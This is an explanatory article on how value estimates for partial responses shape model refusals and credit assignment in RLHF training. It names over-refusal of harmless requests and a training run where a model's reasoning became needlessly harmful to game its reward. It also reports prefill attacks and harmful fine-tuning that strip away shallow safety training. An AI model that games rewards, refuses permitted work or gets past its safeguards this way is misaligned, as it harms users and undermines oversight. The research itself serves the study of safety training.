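# How value estimates on partial responses shape when language models refuse, hedge or commit

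## What it means to score an unfinished response

For a language model, a value estimate is a prediction, made partway through a response, of how the complete response will score. Developers want these predictions because a model writes its answer one small piece at a time, but most of the scores used in training grade only the whole answer. This matters especially for safety, because a single grade at the end doesn't identify the few words that can determine whether a model declines a request, adds a caveat or goes ahead. Those words are often the first ones, since safety training mostly changes how responses open, a pattern researchers call shallow alignment.

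### Writing one token at a time

Large language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token is about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response or the text reaches a length limit. Because each draw involves chance, one prompt can lead to many different responses.

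The *prefix* is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it does, the prefix is treated as the system's current state and the next token as an action. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that an action only makes the string one token longer. When a model is only writing text, no outside event intervenes between one prefix and the next, so all the uncertainty about how the response will end lies in the tokens it has yet to sample.

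The prefix may include words the model didn't write. Some interfaces let a developer supply the opening words of a response, called a *prefill*, which the model then continues. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the developer follows a multiple-choice question with "The best answer is (", which makes the model very likely to continue with a letter. Prefill can also start a response that the model would rarely have begun on its own. Some models don't support prefill, and requests that use it with them return an error.

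### One score for the whole answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. If R is the reward model's score, the training assumes that

P(people prefer response A to response B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For mathematics and code, an automatic check often takes the reward model's place and returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both methods yield one number per complete response.

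A 400-token response may score 0 because of one false sentence, even if the other 380 tokens are fine. Training has to make some tokens more likely and others less likely, but the score alone doesn't identify which. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this difficulty as one reason why credit assignment remains an open research problem. As Shen and colleagues describe it, Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular training method, samples several responses to a prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and applies the result equally to every token of the response. A correct step in a failed solution is therefore discouraged as much as the mistake that caused the failure.

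Tokens can differ greatly in how much they change the chance of success. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of reaching a right answer before and after each step of mathematical solutions. The estimate fell by 0.992 after one false claim, "The only solution is x=0", and rose by 0.430 after a correct step in a counting problem.

An ordinary reward model's output partway through a response is not a reliable running score, because training uses only its output at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, had reward models of seven sizes and types pick the better of two responses from the first half of each. The ordinary models were right between 48% and 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same models, trained additionally to predict their own final score from every earlier position, reached up to 88.9%. The half-finished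 text therefore contained useful information, at least for the larger models, but the usual training had not required them to use it.

### The value of a prefix

The quantity that such a prediction aims at has a standard name and definition. The *value* of a prefix is

V(prefix) = the expected score of the finished response, given the prefix and the model that writes the rest.

"Expected" has its statistical sense of an average over everything the model might write next, each continuation weighted by its probability. Where the score can only be 1 or 0, the value is simply the probability of ending with a 1. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, write it this way for a safety score:

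V(X, Y₁…Yₜ) = P_π( r(X, Y) = 1 | X, Y₁…Yₜ ),

with X for the prompt, Y₁ to Yₜ for the tokens so far, r for the score of the finished response Y, and π for the model that continues.

The value of a prefix depends on π, the model that writes the rest of the response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier cuts off one Claude model in the middle of a streamed response, a different model can continue from the partial text. The value of that text then changes, even though the text itself doesn't, because a different model is writing the ending. *V0.5* (2026) accounts for this dependence in a value model meant to serve many language models by giving it both the prompt and a record of how the language model in question has done on earlier prompts. A single model also changes during training, which is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*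 (2025) explains, developers train value functions on the model's own current outputs rather than on a fixed set of labelled answers.

Value therefore measures the expected outcome after the response continues, not the quality of the partial text itself, as Nikulkov points out. For example, the words "Sure, here are" contain nothing objectionable, but after a request that the model ought to decline, they may still have a low value because of what usually follows them.

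The direct way to measure the value of a prefix is to sample K complete continuations from it, called *rollouts*, score each one, and average the scores. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a training method, VinePPO, that does this at intermediate points of a solution. The average is noisy when K is small. With 16 rollouts and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.125, so an estimate of 0.6 is hard to distinguish from 0.5. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every prefix needs its own K continuations and a 400-token response has 400 prefixes.

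A *critic* is any learned model that estimates the value of a prefix by predicting the score a reward model would give the complete response. Once trained, it takes far less compute than rollouts, but its estimates can be badly wrong. The critic that Wang and colleagues tested predicted a rise of 0.036 at the false claim where rollouts showed a fall of 0.992.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a batch of fake restaurant reviews, which the model should decline to write. A finished response scores 1 if it is acceptable and 0 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each stretch of several tokens as one step and assume the following values.

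| Prefix | Probability of this step | Value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | | 0.70 | |
| The model opens with a refusal | 0.6 | 0.98 | +0.28 |
| The model begins to comply | 0.4 | 0.28 | −0.42 |
| Having begun to comply, it turns back | 0.1 | 0.91 | +0.63 |
| Having begun to comply, it carries on | 0.9 | 0.21 | −0.07 |

Each value is the average of the values that can follow it, weighted by how likely each is:

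0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.588 + 0.112 = 0.70

0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.091 + 0.189 = 0.28

This holds in general because every finished response passes through one of the possible next steps, so averaging over all endings gives the same result as averaging within each next step and then across them. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and Einbinder and colleagues rely on the property for their guarantees. It holds for true values as long as the model writing the response stays the same. A critic's estimates can violate it, and if they tend to rise whatever the model writes, some of them must be wrong.

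The last column shows each step's *advantage*, which is how much the step raises or lowers the value expected before the model chose it. Carrying on with the fake reviews does the actual damage, but it lowers the value by only 0.07 because the model was going to carry on nine times out of ten, and the 0.28 already allowed for that. Most of the loss comes earlier, when the model begins to comply. *OPPO* (2026) takes this change in value as the ideal credit for a token, and shows that the changes along a response always add up to the final score minus the starting value. For a response that begins to comply, turns back and ends up acceptable, the last change is from 0.91 to 1, and the sum is −0.42 + 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.30, which is 1 − 0.70.

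If a different model continued the unfinished reviews and turned back half the time, while the values after turning back or carrying on stayed the same, the value of that prefix would be 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.56. This is twice the earlier value, even though the text is the same.

### Refusals, hedges and commitment

A *refusal* is an explicit statement that the model will not do all or part of what the user asked. The value after the opening refusal in the example is 0.98 and not 1 because the model may still provide what it said it would withhold. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that what models announced and what they delivered differed often enough, in both directions, that they classified responses only by what was delivered. Across 3,200 responses from 16 models to harmful prompts, they counted 17% as full compliance and 4% as partial.

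A *late refusal* comes after the response has begun to comply; in the example, it is the step with probability 0.1. Mild versions are common. The annotation guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) classes the opening of "I can help with creative writing, but I cannot write fake reviews" as compliance, even though the response as a whole is a refusal. The value after a late refusal is 0.91, compared with 0.98 after an immediate one, because the response may already contain a few usable reviews.

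A *hedge* is wording that limits how strongly a claim is made, or a caveat attached to the model's help. Li and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for phrases that soften a refusal, and they found none in the 77 non-compliant responses in their hand-checked sample. A hedge's effect on the value depends on the scoring rule. If the score measures what the user can post, a note that the reviews are "for illustration only" would barely change the value of a response that goes on to supply twenty of them.

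*Commitment* is the point after which nearly all continuations of a prefix end in the same outcome. If responses are scored 1 or 0, the prefix's value is close to 1 or 0 from that point on. The opening refusal has nearly reached this point, but the first words of compliance have not, since about a quarter of their continuations still end well.

Researchers locate the point where a model commits to an outcome by sampling continuations, or rollouts, from successive points in a response. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) studied failed solutions to competition mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes. In the solutions it plots, the success rate is high at the early prefixes, then drops sharply and stays low, so the model could still have recovered until the drop. Correct answers also become more settled as they progress. In *PS-PPO* (2026), which used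 32 rollouts per prefix, 16.9% of one model's eventually correct answers still had a success rate below 80% at the halfway mark, and 7.1% did three quarters of the way through. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) applies the same procedure to a request for a joke that ended in a toxic reply, and looks for the token at which the chance of toxicity jumps. Commitment can also occur before it is visible in the text. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model's preference among a fixed set of answers can become stable before it has written any part of the answer.

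### Three uses of a critic

In training, a critic assigns credit. The model writes a batch of responses, the critic estimates the value at each prefix, and the training software turns those estimates into advantages, which make some tokens more likely in future and others less. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this, trains a critic alongside the model. The critic is not used after training, so users interact only with the model.

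A critic can also help choose tokens during generation, without changing the model. The method of Einbinder and colleagues discards every candidate token that would take the value below a threshold and samples from the rest in their original proportions. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the example would always open with a refusal, and its chance of an acceptable response would rise from 0.70 to at least 0.98 if the critic's estimates were right.

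The remaining use is to stop a response, without supplying a better one. The critic, here called a *streaming classifier*, scores the text as it appears and cuts it off when the score crosses a limit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier, built at Anthropic, that predicts at each token whether the full output will be harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small open model that gives a verdict on every prefix in a single pass. Anthropic labels such a stop a "refusal" in its developer interface, although the model may not have written a refusal and may have been complying when the classifier stopped it.

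These critics are all separate networks or additions to one, but a model may also carry an estimate of value internally. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct, and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction. When they switched off the 1% of neurons in one layer that the predictor relied on most, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers they tried. Switching off the same number at random left it at 74.6%. This suggests that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not yet that the model uses them to forecast success, and the researchers call the causal evidence preliminary. Their tests also centred on whether answers were correct, mostly in mathematics, rather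 than on whether a response to a harmful request is acceptable.

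## How a critic assigns credit to single tokens in training

In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, the training software combines the scores for a batch of responses with the critic's estimates to compute an advantage for each token. It adjusts the model using these advantages, then repeats the process with the adjusted model.

### From one score to an advantage per token

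The software treats the score R as a reward that arrives with the last token. In training from human feedback, every token usually also carries a small penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training began. The penalty on token yₜ is

β × [ log π(yₜ | prefix) − log π_ref(yₜ | prefix) ],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the token, and β sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the tokens the current model might choose, the bracket equals the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the current model opens with a certain word 60% of the time and the reference model did so 30% of the time. The bracket is then log 2, or about 0.69, and with β = 0.05 the word costs 0.035. The penalty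 makes it expensive for the model to drift into strange text that happens to score well. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, write the same trade-off for whole responses, as the expected score minus β times the divergence. Experiments on mathematics often set β to zero, and we leave the penalty out of the examples below.

The critic is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. One pass over a finished response gives a value estimate at every position. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO trains the critic throughout so that it keeps up with the changing model, while the reward model stays fixed.

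The software trains the critic by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and the final score at every position. All positions in one response therefore have the same target, but the critic can learn different values for them because the same prefix appears in several responses with different endings. In the fake-reviews example, the prefix in which the model has begun to comply leads to a score of 1 in 28% of cases and 0 in the rest. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.28, which is the value of that prefix. Only short prefixes recur in this way. A hundred tokens into a response, almost every prefix in the training data is unique, so the critic has to generalise from similar text.

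The next quantity is the temporal-difference error, which compares the critic's estimates before and after a token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here sₜ is the prefix before token t, sₜ₊₁ is the prefix that includes it, and rₜ is the reward given at token t. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but work on language models usually sets γ to 1. Without a KL penalty, δₜ is the change in estimated value for every token except the last, where it is R minus the last estimate. If the critic's estimates are exact, δₜ is the token's true advantage.

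Critics are not exact, so PPO uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the errors from the current token onwards and gives distant ones less weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … , up to the last token.

The software computes each token's credit, Aₜ, backwards from the end of the response, using Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the credit depends on the critic. At λ = 0, the credit is the critic's estimate of the change in value, which has little noise but includes all of the critic's mistakes. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the credit becomes R − V(sₜ), the actual score minus the value before the token. Shen and colleagues describe this setting as unbiased but noisy. A bad critic cannot push the average update in the wrong direction at λ = 1, because its estimate is used only as a baseline.

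Finally, PPO limits how far one batch can move the model. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more likely than before. If turning back from the fake reviews were a single token with probability 0.1, the push would stop at 0.12. Even a well-rewarded turn can therefore need many batches to become common.

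### Credit for a late refusal

The response that begins to write the fake reviews and then turns back scores 1. Its value goes from 0.70 to 0.28 to 0.91, and the final score then replaces the estimate. The table compares the credit from an exact critic at both ends of the range of λ with the credit from a method that treats all tokens alike. Each stretch of text again counts as one step.

| Part of the response | Exact critic, λ = 0 | Exact critic, λ = 1 | Same credit for all tokens |
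|---|---|---|---|
| Begins to comply | −0.42 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Turns back | +0.63 | +0.72 | +0.30 |
| Finishes acceptably | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.30 |

At λ = 0, the critic penalises the opening and rewards the recovery. At λ = 1, the same critic rewards the opening, even though its values are exact, because this response ended well and 1 − 0.70 is positive. An accurate critic is therefore not enough to stop this sample from reinforcing the bad opening. Wang and colleagues, whose work on PPO critics we discuss below, use λ = 1 in their main experiments.

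At intermediate values of λ, the opening's credit depends on how soon the turn comes, because λ applies once per token. At λ = 0.95, a turn 60 tokens after the opening has a weight of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05, so the opening's credit stays near −0.39. If the turn followed immediately, the opening would get about +0.26.

### The same credit for every token

Training a critic takes memory and computation, and many developers do without one. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, describe two popular alternatives, both of which sample several responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced above, uses the whole group's average and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

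A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in the response then gets this same number. If six of eight responses are acceptable, GRPO gives +0.58 to every token in those six and −1.73 to every token in the other two. In a very large group for the fake-reviews prompt, the mean would be 0.70, so each token in the late refusal would get +0.30 before scaling and about +0.65 after.

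The apparent mistake of rewarding the compliant opening mostly disappears over many samples. Of 100 responses that begin to comply, about 28 end acceptably and contribute +0.30 each to the opening, while 72 fail and contribute −0.70 each. The total is −42, or −0.42 per response, which is what the perfect critic gave at λ = 0.

Later in the response, the average credits differ but the average updates still agree. Turning back gets 0.91 − 0.70 = +0.21 on average under uniform credit, against +0.63 from the critic. Carrying on gets 0.21 − 0.70 = −0.49, against −0.07. Uniform credit is 0.42 lower in both cases because it subtracts the value of the prompt from each outcome, while the critic's credit subtracts the value after the response has gone wrong. This shared difference has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1 and so cannot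 all rise or fall together. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) gives the general rule that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token chosen. The agreement is exact only for the plain method, and GRPO's scaling and PPO's clipping both disturb it somewhat.

The methods differ in noise. With an exact critic at λ = 0, the compliant opening gets −0.42 every time. With uniform credit it gets either +0.30 or −0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If a batch contains only one response that begins to comply, the uniform-credit update reinforces that opening 28% of the time. With three such responses and the baseline still at 0.70, this happens about 2% of the time, because all three would have to recover. The noise is a bigger problem in long responses because, as *OPPO* points out, the many tokens that had no influence on the outcome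 still receive its full random variation.

GRPO's uniform credit is also zero when all the responses in a group score the same. If the model handles a prompt acceptably 95% of the time, a group of eight has a 66% chance of containing only acceptable responses. Such a group provides no training signal, even if one response began to comply and then recovered. A critic at λ = 0 could still penalise that opening and reward the recovery.

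Cheng, Huang and colleagues looked for this averaging in real training runs in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026). They recorded the probability of each token before and after single GRPO updates on mathematics problems. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own response's advantage, with many becoming less likely in successful solutions and many becoming more likely in failed ones. When they trained on successful solutions only, the pattern largely disappeared, so it must come from the interaction between successes and failures.

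Their explanation starts from the fact that all tokens share the same network weights. To a first approximation, an update changes the log-probability of token j in proportion to

Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σ Aₖ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩, summed over all other tokens k in the batch.

The vector gⱼ is the direction in which the weights must move to make token j more likely, and the product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ is large when making either token j or token k more likely requires similar weight changes. Cheng and colleagues found that the product is large mainly for two occurrences of the same token that the model had predicted with low confidence. One factor in it is (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the probabilities of the two occurrences. This factor is 0.81 when both probabilities are 10% but only 0.0025 when both are 95%. In one test, the researchers removed some tokens from the update and checked whether another token would have gained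 from them. It would have in about 75% of cases when the removed tokens were low-confidence occurrences of the same token, and in about 50% when they were random.

According to the cancellation hypothesis, wording that successful and failed responses share therefore receives opposite pushes that cancel, while wording more typical of successes keeps its reward. In the fake-reviews example, the words "Sure, here are" appear in the response that recovers and in the many that don't, so the net effect is to make them less likely. To check whether the changes that survive cancellation favour useful tokens, the researchers sampled continuations with and without individual tokens. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely improved the chance of success more than tokens it had made less likely, in both successful and failed solutions. The average gap was small, on the order of thousandths, but it grew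 with batch size and as the number of responses per prompt rose from one to eight.

Training software often splits a batch at random, so responses to one prompt end up in different updates. Based on the hypothesis, Cheng and colleagues instead kept these responses together and balanced the number of successes and failures. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for one model, from 31.9% to 36.1% for another and from 49.1% to 50.8% for a third. This supports the idea that uniform credit works through cancellation within a batch. It is less clear whether cancellation works as well in safety training, because all the experiments used mathematics with right-or-wrong scores, and a well-trained model may produce very few failures to offset a lucky recovery.

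### How well critics track value

An exact critic would clearly help, so it matters how accurate real critics are. VinePPO, published in 2024, used rollouts instead of a critic, which takes orders of magnitude more computation according to *OPPO*. Later studies have kept learned critics for training and used rollouts to check them.

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed check. At five stages of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, they took 64 prompts with eight responses each and sampled 128 continuations at nine points in every response. They checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the continuations' success rate from one point to the next. An ordinary PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last, where guessing would give about 50%. Small, hard-to-measure changes don't explain the result,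 because in a related test with the model held fixed, the ordinary critic reached only 51.2% even on changes larger than one standard error.

Their alternative, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), has the critic predict changes in value and add them up. It uses log-odds, log(V / (1 − V)), because there each token's effect is a single added term:

change in log-odds = log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ],

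where both probabilities also depend on the prefix. In the running example, 16% of acceptable responses begin by complying, compared with 96% of unacceptable ones. The ratio is 1/6, its logarithm is −1.79, and adding that to the log-odds of 0.70 gives the log-odds of 0.28. The TPPO critic outputs one such term per token and still learns only from final scores.

The new critic tracked direction somewhat better than the old one, though not well. With the model held fixed, it got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. During training, it led PPO by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four stages. Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the resulting advantages was right 15 to 20 points more often. This larger gain is less impressive because TPPO's estimates always lie between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, that range ensures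 that R − V has the same sign as it would with the true value, unless the true value is exactly 0 or 1. An ordinary critic's output can fall outside that range and give the wrong sign.

Shan and colleagues blame the ordinary critic's design, which requires it to produce its estimate in a single pass with a fixed number of steps. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential computation than this allows, however large the network is. To test this, the researchers trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of one fixed model. The ordinary critics' error barely fell with size and varied widely between runs.

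The generative critic writes out its reasoning about the partial solution before giving a score from 0 to 10. The value of a partial solution depends on which model completes it, so the critic's prompt includes that model's size and recent success rate. With this information, the trained 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.051. GPT-5, a much stronger general model, had an error of 0.129 with the information and 0.164 without it. Larger generative critics had steadily lower error.

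In training, a critic mainly has to tell better continuations from worse ones. Shan and colleagues also tested this by giving both kinds of critic several possible next segments and checking which one each critic scored highest.

| Number of candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

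The ordinary critic does better here than in the test by Wang and colleagues, perhaps because comparing alternatives is easier than following one response from point to point. It still fails to identify the best of eight candidates four times out of five.

Better critics produced better models in both studies, but the size of the improvement differed greatly. The figures below are average percentage scores on each study's mathematics tests. The first three rows are from Wang and colleagues, and the last is from Shan and colleagues.

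| New critic and model | GRPO | PPO, ordinary critic | PPO, new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| TPPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| TPPO, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.0 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Generative critic, Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

An ordinary critic gave no clear advantage over uniform credit in any row, which helps explain why many developers have dropped it. The generative critic scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO but used about 2.1 times as much compute per step as ordinary PPO. TPPO's gains were much larger on the Qwen models but under one point over GRPO on the Llama model. Oddly, TPPO's critic helped this much even though it was right about direction only slightly more than half the time. This may be partly because these runs used λ = 1, where a token's credit depends more on the level of the estimate than on its small movements,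 and TPPO's levels were also more accurate.

A critic's accuracy also varies along a response, and where it is worst depends on the measure. On competition mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that the TPPO critic's error grew towards the end. Ranking solutions against each other seems to be harder early on. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic to supply the reward, including for solutions that reached a length limit. Given one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at the same problem, the critic ranked the successful one higher 60% of the time after 1,024 tokens and about 84% of the time from 4,096 tokens on. When the researchers cut solutions off at 1,024 tokens and trained on the critic's scores, the success rate on training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy on separate validation problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

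None of this shows how well critics estimate values at the opening words where models decide to refuse, and a brief search found no published measurements of a critic's values around a refusal. The estimates could be good for early refusals and bad for late ones. Refusals tend to use a few stock phrases near the start, and those short prefixes recur often in training, which should make their values much easier to learn than those of a half-finished proof. Late refusals are rarer and follow text that varies from one response to the next, so a critic would see fewer examples of each.

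The nearest work concerns models that decline to answer because they are unsure. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a PPO critic's estimate at the last token to measure confidence and found it a strong baseline. The paper didn't use the estimates at intermediate reasoning steps to decide when the model should decline. One difficulty it raises is that a step that correctly spots an earlier mistake may also signal that the solution is likely to fail. A late refusal could be ambiguous in the same way, because a sentence such as "I shouldn't have started this" improves the likely outcome but also shows that something has already gone wrong.

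### Credit for sentences and segments

Finer credit isn't always better. Chen and colleagues argue that people judge whole sentences, for instance whether a refusal is appropriate, and that splitting a noisy preference score among tokens can amplify the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It rewrites each sentence in several ways, measures how much the reward model's score changes, and gives more credit to sentences that affect the score more. It then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits. They report more stable training with competitive results. The sentence seems a sensible unit for refusals, since "I can't help with that" is one decision spread over several tokens.

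Some methods that adjust credit by token still can't penalise a bad opening in a response that ends well. The schemes that Lafuente-Mercado compares multiply the whole response's advantage by weights that are never negative, so every token of a successful late refusal gets positive or zero credit. *OPPO* computes a separate advantage for each token by comparing how likely the token is with and without the correct answer in the prompt. It then uses the final outcome to set the sign of each advantage, which guards against errors in the estimates but also removes the −0.42 that would discourage the compliant opening.

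The clearest evidence on how the placement of credit affects refusals comes from a study that trained a model without a critic. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) wanted to reduce over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that look dangerous. They suspected that safety-trained models often reject a request without considering what it might mean, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful interpretations in its written reasoning and still give a safe final answer.

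For harmful prompts, an automatic moderation system scored both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning's score rose with its harmfulness, up to a cap of 0.3, and the answer's score rose with its safety. Harmless prompts had a separate score for helpfulness. At first the researchers gave every token the sum of the reasoning and answer scores. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, so only more harmful reasoning could raise the total. The reasoning became far more harmful than necessary, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. When the researchers then skipped responses whose answers already had the top safety score, the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted.

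They solved this by calculating two advantages for each response, one for the reasoning tokens and one for the answer tokens, each relative to the same part of the other responses in the group. Harmful reasoning then increased but remained limited, and the answers stayed safe. This separates credit more strictly than a PPO critic would, because PPO would also give the reasoning tokens credit or blame for how they affected the answer.

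Kim and Kumar compared the models on a combined measure of safety under attack and willingness to answer harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. A perfect model would score 1. The model with separate rewards scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 when all tokens shared the combined reward and 0.892 when they shared a reward for the answer alone. Rewarding the reasoning and separating the credit each came with a gain of about 0.02. The measure is a quadratic mean, which favors lopsided results, so a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. Each figure also comes from a single model, made by averaging the weights of four training runs, so it is hard to say how much of a 0.02 difference is chance.

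The researchers also prefilled the start of the model's reasoning with several harmful sentences written by another model, then let it continue. On one set of harmful prompts, the average safety of the final answers was 0.901 with separate rewards, 0.894 with the shared combined reward and 0.869 with the answer reward alone. On a second set, the figures were 0.815, 0.798 and 0.769. Most of the improvement over the answer reward alone came from rewarding harmful reasoning at all, which gave the model practice in recovering from it. A smaller part came from separating the credit.

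## Why safety training mostly changes the first tokens

Safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities far more at the start of a response than later. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this in small open Llama and Gemma models by comparing each aligned (safety-trained) model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text.

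Aligned models rarely write harmful answers, so the researchers took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had another model, with its safeguards disabled, answer them. They then ran the aligned and base models along these answers and computed, at every position,

D_KL( π_aligned(· | prefix) ‖ π_base(· | prefix) ),

which is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, then, the aligned model predicts the next word in much the same way as a model without safety training.

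The aligned models' refusals also almost always began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model opened 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then started the base models' responses with refusal openings like these. Without an added opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even "I apologize" alone reduced both to about 14%.

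Base models are trained on ordinary text that contains plenty of refusals, so they can already predict how a refusal usually continues. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only its opening words, and the KL measurements suggest that this is largely what happens.

### When someone else supplies the opening

When Qi and colleagues prefilled aligned models' responses with tokens from harmful answers, the rate of harmful output rose quickly with the number of prefilled tokens, from near zero to over 50%. The prefill puts the model at a low-value prefix and skips the choice of first tokens, which safety training changed most.

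The weakness has persisted in newer models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that all the recent open-weight models it tested were vulnerable, including models that resisted harmful requests well under ordinary prompting. The degree of vulnerability varies. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), prefills succeeded 96% of the time against Qwen-3-8B, 90% against Llama-3.1-8B and 86% against Qwen-2.5-7B, but only 23% against the older Llama-2-7B-Chat.

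Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the whole prefix, but a company that hosts its own model can reject prefills. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefills for enforcing a format or keeping Claude in character. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that requests with a prefill now return an error, as they did with Fable 5.1, and that developers should use system prompt instructions instead.

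Rejecting prefills doesn't stop a model from writing a compliant opening itself, either by chance or in response to a manipulative prompt. If it opens by complying 1% of the time, a hundred samples have a 63% chance of including at least one compliant opening. Further training can also restore compliant openings. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which changed the first few tokens the most. After six updates, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

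### Where the training signal comes from

Qi and colleagues suggest that training rarely shows a model how to recover from a bad start. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and people don't normally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad start that it could learn to recover from.

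Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the question into a mathematical one by deriving how much signal each position receives. Every finished response has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training minimises

c × E[Harm] + D_KL( model ‖ base model ),

where c sets how much harm counts against staying close to the base model.

Let hₜ be the expected harm given the prefix through token t. If a response's score is 1 minus its harm, hₜ is 1 minus the value, so hₜ is also a martingale. Its change at each token, Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, is the token's advantage with the sign reversed. Like advantages, these changes average to zero at each step, and they add up to the final harm minus the harm expected at the start.

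To reduce expected harm, training follows its gradient, the direction in which the weights must move. A standard identity gives this as

∇E[Harm] = E[ Harm × Σₜ ∇log P(yₜ | prefix) ].

The term ∇log P(yₜ | prefix) is the direction that makes token yₜ more likely. Statisticians call it the score function, which is unrelated to the score of a response. Its average over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is zero because those probabilities sum to 1.

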